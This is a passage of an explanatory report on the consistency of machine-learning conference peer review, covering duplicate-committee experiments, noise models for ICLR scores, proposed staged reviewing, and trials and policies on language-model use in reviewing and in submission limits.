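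| Papers on which they disagreed | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| The same, for random decisions | 38.7% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49.4% | 50.6% |
| The same, for random decisions | 73.8% | 77.3% |

Beygelzimer and colleagues found no evidence that reviewing had become noisier as the conference grew. Because the 2014 sample was small, the comparison could have missed a modest change.

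The 2021 experiment's 23.0% disagreement rate counts withdrawn papers as agreements. Without those papers, the rate was 26.6%. But some authors put more effort into defending the copy with the higher average score, and for 50 papers they replied only to that copy's reviewers. This probably made the committees disagree more than they otherwise would have.

The committees agreed least about the best papers. One chose 29 for a talk or a "spotlight" and the other chose 25, but only three papers were on both lists. This agreement was 8% better than chance, compared with 35% for acceptances overall. Beygelzimer and colleagues therefore warn that a more selective conference would probably make more arbitrary decisions. Accepting more papers would not help much either. If the committees had also accepted every paper they marked as a possible acceptance, agreement would still have been 35% better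 than chance.

The committees' average scores were barely more correlated after reviewers discussed the papers and read the authors' replies (0.586) than before (0.575). Even when reviewers on each committee settle their differences, the two committees may settle them in different ways. The authors' uneven effort may have hidden some improvement, since it would push the scores of the two copies apart.

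### Scores and later citations

Cortes and Lawrence also investigated where the disagreement in 2014 came from. They modelled the score that reviewer j gave paper i as

yᵢⱼ = fᵢ + bⱼ + εᵢⱼ

where f is the part that all reviewers of the paper share, b is the reviewer's general strictness or generosity, and ε is the reviewer's own opinion of that paper. They fitted this to about 6,000 scores and got variances of 1.28 for f, 0.24 for b and 1.27 for ε. Once they removed differences in strictness, half of the variation in scores therefore came from opinions that other reviewers did not share. In a simulation with three such reviewers per paper, about 62% of accepted papers would be accepted again. This is more than the half they observed, but within the margin of error.

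Seven years after the conference, they checked whether the scores had predicted citations. For the 414 accepted papers, the correlation was 0.05, indistinguishable from zero. They also found later versions of 680 of the 1,264 rejected papers, where the correlation was 0.22. They concluded that reviewers had been good at identifying poor papers but poor at identifying good ones. Other venues published 427 of the rejected papers. One rejected paper has more citations than all but two of the accepted ones.

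The comparison is somewhat unfair to the reviewers. Accepted papers mostly had high scores, and a narrow range of scores weakens any correlation. The main score was also meant to measure a paper's quality, and reviewers rated its likely impact separately. Those impact ratings did predict citations of accepted papers, though weakly, with a correlation of 0.16. The best predictor was reviewers' confidence in their own judgment, with a correlation of 0.25. Cortes and Lawrence suspect that a clearly written paper is both easier to judge and more likely to attract citations.

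### Estimating noise from one set of reviews

The 2021 experiment added about 10% to the reviewers' workload, and no machine-learning conference of this size appears to have used a second committee since. But one set of reviews already contains some of the information a second committee would provide. If one paper gets scores of 7, 8 and 7 and another gets 3, 4 and 3, new reviewers would probably rank them in the same order. If the scores are 3, 8 and 5 for one paper and 7, 4 and 6 for the other, new reviewers could easily reverse the order.

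*Review noise* measures how much reviews of the same paper differ, relative to how much papers differ. The simplest model treats each review score as x = s + e, where s is the paper's quality, with variance 1 across papers, and e is an error with variance v, drawn independently for each review. Two reviews of the same paper then have a correlation of 1/(1 + v), and the average scores of two panels with k reviewers each have a correlation of k/(k + v). In 2014 the committees' average scores had a correlation of 0.55, which with three reviewers per paper implies a review noise v of about 2.45.

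In *The Review Lottery*, Huang (2026) applied a model of this kind to 36,113 papers submitted from 2017 to 2025 to ICLR, which publishes its reviews. Huang estimated the noise for each year, simulated two committees per paper, and used past decisions to turn their scores into acceptances or rejections. The simulated committees disagreed on 20% to 25% of papers.

Huang then checked the method against the 2021 experiment. With four reviewers per paper, probably the usual number that year, the model predicted disagreement on 21.9% of papers that reached a decision. The actual figure was 26.6%. The prediction was likely too low partly because ICLR's final scores come after discussion has brought reviewers closer together, which the model counts as agreement about quality. Another likely reason is that the model treats area chairs' decisions as perfectly predictable. Adding randomness to those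 decisions raised the prediction to 25.7%. Public scores therefore give a rough estimate of disagreement, which is probably too low.

Huang found no reliable trend over the nine years. With two reviewers per paper, the simulated disagreement rose by 0.62 percentage points a year, but about two-thirds of the rise came from withdrawals. Authors increasingly withdrew papers with low scores, which any committee would have rejected, and this left a larger share of borderline papers.

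### ICLR from 2023 to 2027

A second study, *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To* (Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker, 2026), found that reviews had become less informative. It used first-round scores, mostly from before reviewers had influenced each other. The data run to ICLR 2027, whose reviews appeared in autumn 2026. By 6 November, ICLR 2027 had 40,458 papers with public ratings, more than twice as many as the year before. Those papers had 125,048 reviews, or about 188 years of full-time work at three hours per review.

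Their model assumes that quality and errors follow normal distributions, and that the noise is the same for every paper and reviewer. Their simulated conference ranks papers by average first-round rating, accepts the top 32%, and breaks ties at random. At the real ICLR, area chairs decide after discussion. "Quality" in this model means whatever judgment a paper's reviewers share, including any shared prejudice. Every figure in the table except the number of papers comes from the model rather than from a count of real decisions.

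| ICLR | Papers reviewed | Correlation between two reviews | Accepted papers that belong in the top 32% | Papers in the top tenth that are rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 4,833 | 0.27 | 67.5% | 13% |
| 2024 | 6,954 | 0.23 | 65.7% | 15% |
| 2025 | 11,423 | 0.22 | 64.8% | 16% |
| 2026 | 18,791 | 0.20 | 63.9% | 17% |
| 2027 | 40,458 | 0.19 | 58.5% | 25% |

The decline up to 2025 came from a narrower spread between papers, not from careless reviewing. The variance between papers fell from 0.73 in 2023 to 0.49 in 2025, so disagreement among reviewers had more effect on the ranking. That disagreement fell slightly, with the variance of ratings for the same paper going from 2.27 to 2.05. The share of ratings that were an 8, a clear vote to accept, fell from 12.0% to 7.8%. Arbuzov and colleagues cannot tell whether there were proportionally fewer outstanding papers or whether reviewers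 had become reluctant to give high ratings.

The larger drop in 2027 came mostly from changes in the review process. ICLR cut the number of possible ratings from six to four, and the average number of reviews per paper fell from 3.9 to 3.1. The share of accepted papers that belong in the top 32% fell by 5.4 percentage points. In the model, fewer reviews account for 2.5 to 3.1 of those points, the coarser scale for 1.6 to 2.2, and greater noise for 0.7. The first two are ranges because the effect of each change depends on which one the model applies first.

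The coarse scale does harm because it creates ties. With three reviews on a scale of 1 to 4, many papers get the same average, such as 2.33 from two 2s and a 3. In the simulation, 17% of papers were above this average and 21% were exactly on it. Accepting 32% therefore meant choosing about 15 of every 21 tied papers at random. Real area chairs can read the reviews instead, so this part of the loss may be smaller in practice. More reviews may also have arrived after 6 November. Going back to the 2026 average of 3.9 reviews per paper would take reviewers roughly another 50 years of full-time work and recover only 2.3 of the 5.4 points.

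This is consistent with Huang, who used final scores. Arbuzov and colleagues also found no trend in final scores, and their noise estimates for 2023 to 2025 nearly match Huang's. The two studies differ because discussion makes reviewers agree more. For papers not withdrawn in 2025, the correlation between two recorded ratings rose from 0.15 before discussion to 0.33 after.

To test whether more agreement means better decisions, Arbuzov and colleagues simulated the score changes as if reviewers had learned nothing new about the papers. Agreement rose, but the share of accepted papers that deserved acceptance fell from 61.3% to 57.7%. Agreement can therefore rise without better decisions, but this doesn't mean real discussions do harm, because the simulation excluded any benefit from authors correcting reviewers' mistakes. The 2021 experiment, which is better evidence on this point, found almost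 no change in agreement between committees.

### A process in stages

Conferences have mostly responded to growth by limiting submissions, which reduces the work but leaves the method of judging unchanged. Arbuzov, Mosbacker and Bei (2026), in *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit*, propose spending full reviews only on the strongest candidates. For every 1,000 submissions, the process would run as follows:

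1. An AI system checks whether each paper is clearly written and free of basic errors, and turns back about 200.
2. The system drafts a short summary of each remaining paper, giving the problem, the idea, the claimed result and the evidence. The authors correct and approve it.
3. Every submission names one of its authors as a reader. A reader puts ten summaries in order, which takes about an hour, and twenty different readers judge each paper.
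4. The best 300 papers get three full reviews each, and the conference accepts 245.

For 1,000 papers, the staged process needs 1,600 hours of sorting and 1,800 hours of full reviews, at two hours per review. This excludes about half an hour per paper for authors to correct the summary. A conference that did not want AI to reject papers could skip the first step, which would add about 400 hours. Three full reviews for every paper would take 6,000 hours. At that rate, NeurIPS needed about 184,000 hours for its 30,709 submissions in 2026.

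In simulations calibrated to the NeurIPS experiments, the staged process accepted 95.5% of papers ranked between the top 3% and the top 10%, compared with 74% for the current process. The staged process does better largely because it gathers more opinions. With a noise variance of 2.45, the average of three reviews correlates with quality at 0.74, and the average of twenty at 0.94.

That calculation assumes that people can judge a paper about as well by reading a summary for six minutes as by reviewing all of it, which nobody has tested. The closest precedent is the ALMA observatory, where astronomers who apply for telescope time rank each other's proposals in sets of ten. Their rankings varied about as much as expert panels' scores did before discussion. But a telescope proposal describes planned work, whereas the value of a machine-learning paper often depends on details that a summary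 leaves out, such as whether the authors tuned the baseline. A paper with an exaggerated claim could displace a more modest one before anyone read either in full. The 700 papers that did not reach the last stage would also get no written review.

### Whether reviews have become worse

*Is Peer Review Really in Decline?* (Kuznetsov, Nayak and colleagues, January 2026) tested the common belief that reviews have become worse. The researchers sampled about 1,000 reviews per year from ICLR, NeurIPS and ACL Rolling Review, which serves conferences on language research. They gave reviews a score that combined six measurements, including how much the review contained, whether it told authors what to do, and whether it tied its criticism to specific parts of the paper.

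The median score did not consistently decline at any of the three venues, and it rose slightly in a few years. The worst tenth of reviews did not consistently decline either. The scores agreed fairly well with human ratings, with correlations of 0.5 to 0.8. The worst review in the sample consisted of the words "I will add it tomorrow", while the best ran to ten pages, and the paper's authors offered its reviewer co-authorship.

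The evidence is strongest for ICLR, because the other two venues publish mostly reviews of accepted papers. The measurements also cannot detect every fault, since a long, specific review full of references to the paper would score well even if its main objection was wrong.

Decisions can get worse even when reviews stay as good as before. Kuznetsov and colleagues measured individual reviews, whereas Arbuzov and colleagues measured how well the ratings sort papers. Sorting became harder between 2023 and 2025 because the papers' ratings moved closer together, which has no direct effect on how useful a review is to the paper's author. In 2027 the main problems were too few reviews and too few rating levels, neither of which makes an individual review worse.

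Growth alone could also explain why researchers think that review quality has declined. If 5% of reviews were bad every year, ICLR authors would have received about 900 bad reviews in 2023 and more than 6,000 in 2027. Kuznetsov and colleagues suggest that social media makes bad reviews more visible.

### Scores in different research areas

The estimates of noise assume that a score means the same thing in every field. Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Reviewer Scores Are Not Comparable Across Research Areas in ML Peer Review*, tested this assumption on 50,289 papers submitted to ICLR between 2021 and 2026. Among papers with an average score of about 5, acceptance rates averaged 52.6% in the five topics where they were highest and 6.6% in the five where they were lowest.

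This eightfold difference is between the extremes, and it combines six years in which scoring changed. For ten fast-growing topics, the typical score fell from 5.46 in 2025 to 4.29 in 2026, so a 5 was a much better score in 2026. A topic with most of its papers in 2026 would therefore look favoured.

In 2026, the median gap in acceptance rate between two topics at a score of about 5 was 6.2 percentage points. Luck could produce a gap of that size, since the median gap would be about 6 points if every topic had 50 papers at that score, each with a 30% chance of acceptance. A statistical test of all topics together provides better evidence. In that test, a paper's topic helped to predict the decision even when the score and year were known. The result was significant but not overwhelming, with p-values between 0.005 and 0.03 depending on the method. Topic probably matters, but the size of the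 typical effect is uncertain.

Xu and colleagues object that nobody outside the conference can tell whether these differences are justified or reflect a fashion for certain topics. They do not claim that the differences are unfair. Reviewers may be stricter in one area than in another, and a good area chair would allow for that. Areas may also have good reasons to value different things, such as proofs in theory and careful engineering in systems research. Xu and colleagues want conferences to publish acceptance rates by area and score, and research communities to write down what they expect of a paper.

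Differences between areas also affect what the noise estimates mean. If all the reviewers in one area are generous, they agree with each other, and the model of Arbuzov and colleagues counts their generosity as higher quality. The review process can therefore look reliable because reviewers share a bias.

### Error or taste

Some of the disagreement in 2021 clearly arose because one committee missed an incorrect proof, a flawed method or very similar earlier work that the other noticed. The conference rejected four papers that one committee had accepted, because the other had found a fatal flaw.

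More often, the papers were close calls. Beygelzimer and colleagues showed area chairs the other committee's reviews and asked them to explain the difference. In 48% of the answers, the area chairs said the paper was borderline and there was no real disagreement. In 45%, they stood by their own committee's decision, and in 7% they thought the other committee was right. The answers covered fewer than half of the disputed papers, and people seldom admit a mistake. But the recommendations that area chairs had entered earlier also suggest that many of these papers were close calls. Disagreement falls from 23.0% to 16.0% if a weak acceptance paired with a rejection counts as agreement, and so does a weak rejection paired with an ordinary acceptance.

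Even people who know a paper thoroughly disagree about its value, so careful reviewing could not remove all disagreement. In a survey at the same conference, co-authors who ranked their joint papers disagreed about the order of two papers about a third of the time.

Cortes and Lawrence argue that conferences should not try to remove all disagreement between committees. Two committees that accepted the papers with the most references would agree perfectly and choose badly. When reviewers make mistakes, it may be better for them to make different ones, so that an unusual paper does not meet the same objection everywhere. In the ICLR model, a paper right at the borderline has about a 40% chance of acceptance. If that chance were the same and independent each time, the paper would have a 78% chance of getting in within three attempts. But each attempt takes the authors months and gives reviewers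 another paper to read.

Luck matters a great deal for a young researcher with two or three submissions, whether it comes from reviewers' errors or their tastes. Cortes and Lawrence therefore warn employers against judging people by their number of papers at leading conferences.

They also suggest that reviewers give separate scores for clarity, rigour, significance and originality, which the committee would combine by an agreed rule. At present, one reviewer may reject a paper for lacking originality while another accepts it for its rigour, even though they agree on both points. Separate scores would reveal that agreement, but they would not help when one reviewer finds a mistake in a proof and the other does not.

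## The ICML 2026 trial of language models in reviewing

### AI-written reviews at ICLR 2026

People wrote all the reviews in the 2014 and 2021 experiments, but many reviewers now use language models for at least part of the work. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that 10.6% of reviewers at ICLR 2024 used one to help draft their reviews.

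In November 2025 the practice became a public controversy. Graham Neubig of Carnegie Mellon University had received reviews of his ICLR 2026 papers that seemed unusually wordy and asked for odd statistical analyses. He offered a reward to anyone who scanned the conference for AI-written text. Pangram, which sells a detector for such text, took up the offer and screened all 75,800 reviews. It classified 21%, about 16,000, as fully AI-generated and found signs of AI in more than half, according to Slashdot's *Major AI Conference Flooded With Peer Reviews Written Fully By AI*.

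Some LLM-generated reviews could be identified without a detector. *ICLR, LLM-Generated Reviews, and What the Data Shows* describes a reviewer who complained of "too much empty space" in a paper, probably because the model could not read the figures. Another reviewer had pasted in the model's opening remarks along with the review.

False alarms on purely human writing cannot explain the 21%. Pangram also ran its detector on ICLR reviews from 2022, before chatbots were in wide use. It classified none as fully AI-generated and about one in 1,000 as lightly edited by AI. The 2022 set had more than 10,000 reviews, according to Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review* (2025).

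However, the 2022 set contains no reviews that a person wrote and a model then polished. Kim and colleagues, who ran the ICML trial, cite a test on about 50,000 reviews in which five detectors often labelled polished human reviews as AI-written. Some of the 21% may be polished human reviews too. Pangram's detector also missed some reviews that a model had clearly written. Its figure is therefore better evidence of how much text came from models than of how many reviewers let a model judge the paper for them.

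ICLR allowed reviewers to use language models if they disclosed it and took responsibility for the result, as ICLR (2025) reminded them during the controversy. It refused to punish anyone based on a detector's output alone.

The effect of AI-written reviews on decisions was unknown. Pangram found that they gave higher scores than other reviews, while earlier analyses had found that they gave lower ones. Unlike a randomised trial, neither comparison can separate the effect of using a model from possible differences in experience, workload or generosity between reviewers who rely on one and those who don't.

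### Two policies

ICML banned language models from reviewing in 2025. The 2026 chairs surveyed reviewers that November and found them divided. In *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for LLMs in reviews* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2025), the chairs wrote that some researchers saw an opportunity to improve peer review and others saw "a grave danger to the future of academia". They decided to use two policies at once.

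Under the *conservative* policy, reviewers could not use a language model at any stage, except incidentally in tools such as web search and spell-checkers. Under the *permissive* policy, they could use one to understand the paper and related work, and to polish what they had written. They could not ask the model to judge the paper, list its strengths and weaknesses, suggest questions for the authors or draft the review.

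For 29% of main-track papers, the authors insisted on the conservative policy, and for the rest they accepted either. Among reviewers, 16% preferred the conservative policy, 34% preferred the permissive one and 50% did not mind. The organisers gave each reviewer one policy for all their papers and did not override anyone's stated preference.

### How the trial worked

Kim and colleagues randomised papers and reviewers separately. They started with the 16,877 papers whose authors accepted either policy and switched a random tenth of them to the conservative policy. Only conservative-policy reviewers could review those papers. The table compares the switched papers with those that were not switched.

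| | Conservative | Permissive |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 1,686 | 15,191 |
| Accepted | 27.0% | 26.5% |
| Average score (1 to 6) | 3.31 | 3.32 |
| Average confidence of reviewers (1 to 5) | 3.57 | 3.55 |
| Average length of a review, in characters | 3,383 | 3,633 |
| Area chairs' rating of the reviews (−2.5 to 2.5) | −0.05 | 0.03 |

The first three outcomes are almost identical. The margin of error on the difference in acceptance is about ±2.2 percentage points, so the policy could have had a small effect that the trial missed. Permissive-policy papers could also get some of their reviews from conservative-policy reviewers, which makes the two groups more alike.

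The second randomisation does not have that weakness. It covered reviewers who did not mind which policy they got and whose papers all allowed the permissive one. The organisers assigned 1,008 to the conservative policy and 912 to the permissive policy. There were 940 papers with at least one reviewer from each group. The average difference in score between the groups was 0.002 points, with a margin of error of about 0.07.

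Permissive reviews were longer in both comparisons, by 250 characters in the first and 199 in the second. The paper's abstract gives the increase as 5.5% to 7%, and its introduction as up to 7.7%. The averages in the table give an increase of 7.4%.

Area chairs rated the permissive reviews slightly higher in the first comparison but not in the second. About half of that advantage disappeared when Kim and colleagues adjusted for review length. They also cite an experiment at NeurIPS 2022 in which people rated reviews higher after researchers padded them without adding anything useful. The higher rating is therefore weak evidence that the permissive reviews were better.

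The two policies could have led to different decisions even though the averages were equal. A conference that accepts about a quarter of its papers will accept roughly that share of both groups unless one policy makes reviewers noticeably kinder, and the trial is good evidence that the permissive policy did not. But reviewers could have become better or worse at telling good papers from bad ones without changing the averages. Detecting that would require an independent measure of which papers were good.

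### Forbidden use and what the trial measured

Many reviewers did not follow their policy. In July 2026, after the review process had ended, 1,486 reviewers and area chairs answered an anonymous survey. Of the 732 reviewers who said they were under the conservative policy, 22.5% admitted using a language model. Of the 425 under the permissive policy, 91.5% had used one, and 36.5% had used it in a way the policy explicitly banned. About 24% had asked it to suggest feedback or questions, 16% had it draft an outline or part of the review, and 15% had it identify strengths or weaknesses. Another 41% had used it to check technical correctness, which the policy neither allowed nor banned.

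Respondents who admitted questionable use often blamed their workload or said the rules were unclear. The real rates may be higher, because only about 7% of the programme committee replied and the organisers excluded reviewers they had already caught.

Kim and colleagues also ran Pangram's detector on 500 reviews from each randomised group. It classified 48% of the reviews written under the conservative policy and 35% of those under the permissive policy as entirely human-written. This gap of 13 percentage points is much smaller than the survey's 69. The detector and the survey measure different things, since a reviewer who asks a chatbot to explain a theorem may leave no trace of it in the review. Some reviewers under the conservative policy may also have been unwilling to admit breaking the rules, even anonymously.

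The trial therefore measured the effect of being given a policy, not the effect of using a language model. Suppose that using a language model makes a reviewer score papers half a point higher. If the policy changed the behaviour of 69% of reviewers, average scores would differ by about 0.35 points, which the trial would easily have detected. If it changed the behaviour of only 13%, the difference would be about 0.065 points, which is within the margin of error, so the trial could miss a substantial effect of language models on scores.

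Kim and colleagues reply that the policy did change how much reviewers used language models, so disobedience alone cannot explain the lack of effect. They are right, and for a conference choosing between these two policies, the effect of the policy is more useful to know anyway. But neither policy allowed a model to write the review, so the trial provides little evidence about the kind of review that caused the controversy at ICLR.

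About three-quarters of the reviewers who had used a model said that it had saved them time, and about as many said that it had improved their reviews. The area chairs who compared reviews of the same papers saw no improvement. The models may have saved time, but nobody measured it.

### The rejected papers

The organisers enforced the conservative policy with a hidden marker in each paper's PDF. If a reviewer gave the PDF to a language model and copied its answer into the review, the review would usually contain a recognisable trace. People checked every suspected case. The organisers calculated that the method had about a one in 10,000 chance of wrongly flagging even one of the roughly 53,000 conservative-policy reviews.

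In March 2026, *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues) reported 795 flagged reviews by 506 reviewers who had agreed not to use a language model. Of these reviewers, 398 were reciprocal reviewers, the authors whom ICML requires to review. ICML desk-rejected the 497 papers for which they were the designated reviewers, about 2% of all submissions. The other 108 were not reciprocal reviewers for any active submission, so there was no paper to reject. Agarwal and colleagues at first linked the rejected papers to all 506 reviewers, and corrected this on 26 March.

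The organisers also deleted the flagged reviews. They removed 51 reviewers from the pool because more than half of their reviews had been flagged, and some area chairs had to find replacements at short notice.

The method caught 1.5% of reviews under the conservative policy, while 22.5% of reviewers admitted using a model. The method could detect only careless copying, and researchers knew about it for almost the whole review period. The same check flagged 2.9% of reviews under the permissive policy, which the organisers did not punish.

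One objection to the penalty is that rejecting a paper punishes all its authors, at least three on average at ICML, for what one of them did as a reviewer. A student could lose a place at the conference because a senior co-author pasted in a chatbot's answer. Agarwal and colleagues do not address this in the announcement. They expressed regret for the disruption, but stressed that every flagged reviewer had explicitly agreed to the rule and that none had been forced into the conservative policy against a stated preference.

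There is still a case for the penalty. Under reciprocal reviewing, a paper's authors owe the conference reviews in return for those they receive, and the designated reviewer does this work for all of them. Banning only the reviewer would be fairer to the co-authors but probably a weaker deterrent. The timing also limited the harm, since authors rejected in March could still submit to NeurIPS in May.

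### Feedback for reviewers at ICLR 2025

Conferences have also tried giving reviewers or authors an official AI system. The best evidence comes from ICLR 2025, where Thakkar and colleagues used a model to comment on reviews instead of papers. They randomly chose about half of the 44,831 reviews. An hour after a reviewer submitted one of these, the system searched it for vague criticisms, questions that the paper already answered, and rude remarks. If it found any and its suggestions passed automated checks, it sent the suggestions privately to the reviewer, who could ignore them.

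One reviewer asked, "How is the performance on Llama?" The system flagged that the paper already had results for Llama 2. The reviewer then asked about Llama 3 on a particular dataset, which the paper's existing tables did not cover.

Reviewers revised 26.6% of the 18,946 reviews that received feedback, compared with 9.4% in the control group. Being selected for feedback made reviews only 14 words longer on average, because most reviewers changed nothing. Two researchers compared 100 reviews before and after revision, without knowing which was which, and preferred the revised version 89 times. But Thakkar and colleagues had picked reviews whose writers accepted most of the suggestions, so the typical benefit was smaller.

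Authors wrote 6% longer replies to reviewers selected for feedback. The conference accepted 32.3% of papers with at least one selected review and 30.8% of the others, a difference that chance could explain. The system seldom corrected misunderstandings of a paper, because its designers required it to be certain and to quote the relevant passage before doing so. The trial shows that feedback can make some reviews more specific, but not that it makes them more accurate.

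### AI reviews at AAAI-26

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) went further for its 2026 conference, adding one clearly labelled AI review to each of the 22,977 papers that entered full review. The AI reviews gave no scores or recommendations and did not replace any human reviewer. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) reports that the system wrote them all in less than a day, at under a dollar per paper. OpenAI, a conference sponsor, donated the computing.

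The system examined each paper in five stages, covering its argument, presentation, experiments, correctness and significance. It could run code to check calculations and search the web for related work. It then drafted a review, criticised the draft and revised it.

Biswas and colleagues received 5,834 survey responses from authors, reviewers and area chairs, who rated reviews on a scale from −2 to 2. On average, they rated AI reviews higher than human ones on six of nine questions. The largest lead was 0.67 points, for finding technical errors. On the other three questions, respondents thought AI reviews were more likely than human ones to dwell on minor issues, contain technical errors and make unhelpful suggestions. The most common complaint in written comments was that AI reviews judged novelty and importance poorly.

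The respondents knew which reviews came from AI, and those with strong opinions about it were probably more likely to reply. To get a more objective measure, Biswas and colleagues had a language model insert errors into published papers, making 783 versions with one error each. The full system found 64% of the errors, while a model given a single instruction to review the paper found 43%. The full system found 76% of errors in correctness but only 45% of those concerning a paper's significance, which is consistent with the complaints. Real mistakes may be harder or easier to find than planted ones.

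AAAI gave every paper an AI review, so it had no control group to show whether the reviews changed any decisions. Only 14% of the reviewers and chairs who answered said the AI review had changed their view of the paper.

### The experiment at NeurIPS 2026

NeurIPS designed its 2026 experiment to show more directly how reviewers use a language model. Reviewers and authors had to volunteer. For each paper, the organisers randomly assigned a participating reviewer to work without assistance, to use a model freely on the conference's website, or to use it there with structured guidance. Area chairs then rated the reviews without knowing which method each reviewer had used.

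The website records all of the reviewers' prompts and the model's responses, so the organisers do not have to rely on a detector or on people's memories. They still cannot stop a reviewer in the unassisted group from opening a chatbot in another window. NeurIPS does not appear to have published any results by early December 2026.

### AI reviews against paid experts

The strongest claim for AI reviewing comes from outside machine learning. *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026) used 124 draft papers from a Harvard service that pays outside experts to help academics improve their work before submitting it to a journal. The experts had written 134 reviews, which former journal editors called among the best they had seen. Most authors who answered a survey rated their review as high or very high quality.

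King and Worthington had Claude Opus 4.8 review the same papers. GPT-5.5, a model from a different company, then compared each AI review with the human one. It compared every pair in both orders, and a review won only if GPT-5.5 chose it both times (Dolan, 2026, *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons*). When GPT-5.5 was also given the full paper, it chose the AI review in at least 132 of the 134 pairs.

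Because an AI judge might favour AI prose, King and Worthington also rewrote the human reviews in the style of an AI and, separately, compared only reviews of similar length. The AI reviews still came out ahead in both cases. Turner (2026) reports in *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews* that three former editors, who did not know that AI had written any of the reviews, preferred the AI review in 26 of 30 judgments. The AI reviews also made about a third as many incorrect claims about the papers. Accuracy matters more than the judges' preferences, since a confident and well-organised review can still be wrong.

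Erz (2026) lists several objections in *Gary King is Wrong About Peer-Review*. A language model devised the criteria for comparing the reviews, though experts checked them. Almost all the papers were quantitative. The editors may not have known the subjects well enough to notice what a review had missed. Their 30 judgments covered only ten pairs of reviews, so a few unusual papers could have strongly influenced the result.

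These objections weaken the claim that AI is better at everything, but they do not account for such a wide margin. A more important limit is that the Harvard service asks reviewers to help the author, while a conference also needs them to help decide which papers to accept. King and Worthington did not test how well AI helps with that decision, or whether authors who followed its advice ended up with better papers.

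### Unstable scores

A model can write a useful list of a paper's faults without applying a consistent standard for how many should lead to rejection. In *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, Guo (2026) gave ICLR 2027 submissions to twenty models before the conference made its decisions. Claude Opus 4.6 and 5.5 ranked 57 papers in a similar order, with a correlation of 0.73, but the shares they would have accepted differed by 44 percentage points. In another test, Guo told the two versions that the conference accepts 30% of papers, and the gap was 79 points.

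Much of the difference came from the later version's harsher critiques. A conference that set a minimum AI score one year could therefore accept far fewer papers the next, only because the company had updated its model. Guo concludes that organisers would have to check any such threshold against human decisions for every new version.

The models also rarely gave extreme scores. On ICLR's four-point scale, they gave a 2 or a 3 in 473 of 475 reviews, compared with 60 of 72 human reviews. The models' scores can therefore hardly distinguish an excellent paper from a decent one.

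Models from different companies also disagree about how to rank papers. In *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026), six AI reviewers rated the same 150 papers. Four rated at least 80% of the papers a weak accept or better, while the other two did so for 7% to 17%. The rank correlations between models ranged from 0.15 to 0.66. Human reviewers at ICLR 2026 were no more consistent, with a correlation of about 0.2. On 50 ICLR papers, *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026) found a correlation of 0.62 between one model's scores and the average human score, and almost none for another model.

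Repeating a review with the same model causes less trouble. Voss (2026), in *56.5% Score Drift*, reports on a University of Auckland study in which the most consistent model gave the same score in all ten reviews for only 56.5% of papers. The scores are more consistent than this figure suggests, because if all papers were equally easy to score, a model that gave its usual score 94% of the time would produce about the same result.

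Tests on papers with known decisions can overstate a model's ability, for the same reason contaminated benchmarks do. Guo found that Opus 5.5 could name the first author of 27 ICLR 2026 papers from the title alone. Opus 4.6 accepted all 11 of the already decided papers it said it recognised, when about five acceptances would have been expected. AI tools for checking research are also easy to fool, according to Ananya's *AI tools meant to vet science are surprisingly easy to fool* (2026). A conference that relied on their scores would give authors a reason to write for the model instead of the reader.

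## Submission limits, compulsory reviewing and checks for AI-written papers

Language models also help people write papers, and by 2026 some conferences and journals were receiving more papers than their reviewers could handle. Several responded by limiting how many papers each author could submit, requiring authors to review more, or rejecting papers that a model appeared to have written.

### TMLR's quotas

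The journal TMLR accepts submissions all year. It received about 150 a month in 2024 (Cho, Kamath and colleagues, *2024 TMLR Annual Report*, 2024). The time it took to receive 500 submissions later fell from about 60 days to 19, a rate of nearly 800 a month. On 1 July 2026, TMLR introduced yearly quotas for authors.

The simplest quota counts each paper as one against every author's limit. Shah (2026), in *How Many Submissions May an Author Make?*, objects that a senior researcher who reached the limit would then block junior co-authors who had submitted little. Counting an equal fraction of the paper against each author would avoid this, but it would encourage people to add names, since a paper with nine authors would use only a ninth as much of each author's quota as a paper written alone. Shah proposes a compromise in which the amount counted against each author falls more slowly as authors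 are added.

TMLR adopted this rule. According to TMLR's *Submission Guidelines and Editorial Policies*, an author who always works alone may submit two papers a year, and one whose papers all have nine authors may submit nine. Everyone starts the year with a budget of 2. With these numbers, a paper with *a* authors costs each of them

f(a) = 1 / (1 + 1/2ᵖ + 1/3ᵖ + … + 1/aᵖ)

Nine papers with nine authors each must use up the budget of 2, so the sum in the brackets must equal 4.5 when a is 9. This gives p ≈ 0.54 and the following costs.

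| Authors on the paper | Cost to each author | Papers a year, if all are this size |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.59 | 3 |
| 5 | 0.32 | 6 |
| 9 | 0.22 | 9 |

A researcher who submits one paper alone, two papers with five authors each and one with nine uses 1.00 + 0.64 + 0.22 = 1.86 of a budget of 2. The remaining 0.14 is too little for another nine-author paper. Every author of a paper needs enough budget for it, and desk-rejected papers count too. TMLR's reviewers and action editors get a budget of 4.

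Under this rule, authors can still gain some credit by adding names. Shah uses a model of credit in which the first of *a* authors gets a share of 1/(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/a). An author working alone can submit two papers, which earn 2 units of credit. If the author adds eight names to every paper, the limit rises to nine papers worth 0.35 each, or 3.2 units. Setting p to 1 would remove this advantage but would limit a researcher in a nine-person team to five papers a year.

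However, added authors also use up their own quotas. Nine researchers working alone could submit 18 papers in total, but only nine if they all signed every paper. Padding the author list therefore helps mainly when the extra authors had no papers of their own to submit. TMLR threatens lifetime bans for people who get round the quota with duplicate accounts. It does not appear to have published figures on submissions since the quotas began.

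### Limits and reviewing duties at ICLR

For its 2027 conference, ICLR limited each author to 20 submissions, of which at most one could have no author qualified to review. To qualify, a researcher needed at least one accepted paper at a major conference or journal on ICLR's list. ICLR said it would desk-reject excess papers at random until every author was within both limits.

The limit of 20 papers per author could not reduce total submissions much, since fewer than 0.2% of authors had exceeded it the year before. The ICLR chairs write in *Submission policies for ICLR 2027* that they find it hard to imagine anyone contributing meaningfully to 20 papers. They chose a generous limit because junior researchers cannot always control which papers their supervisors put their names on.

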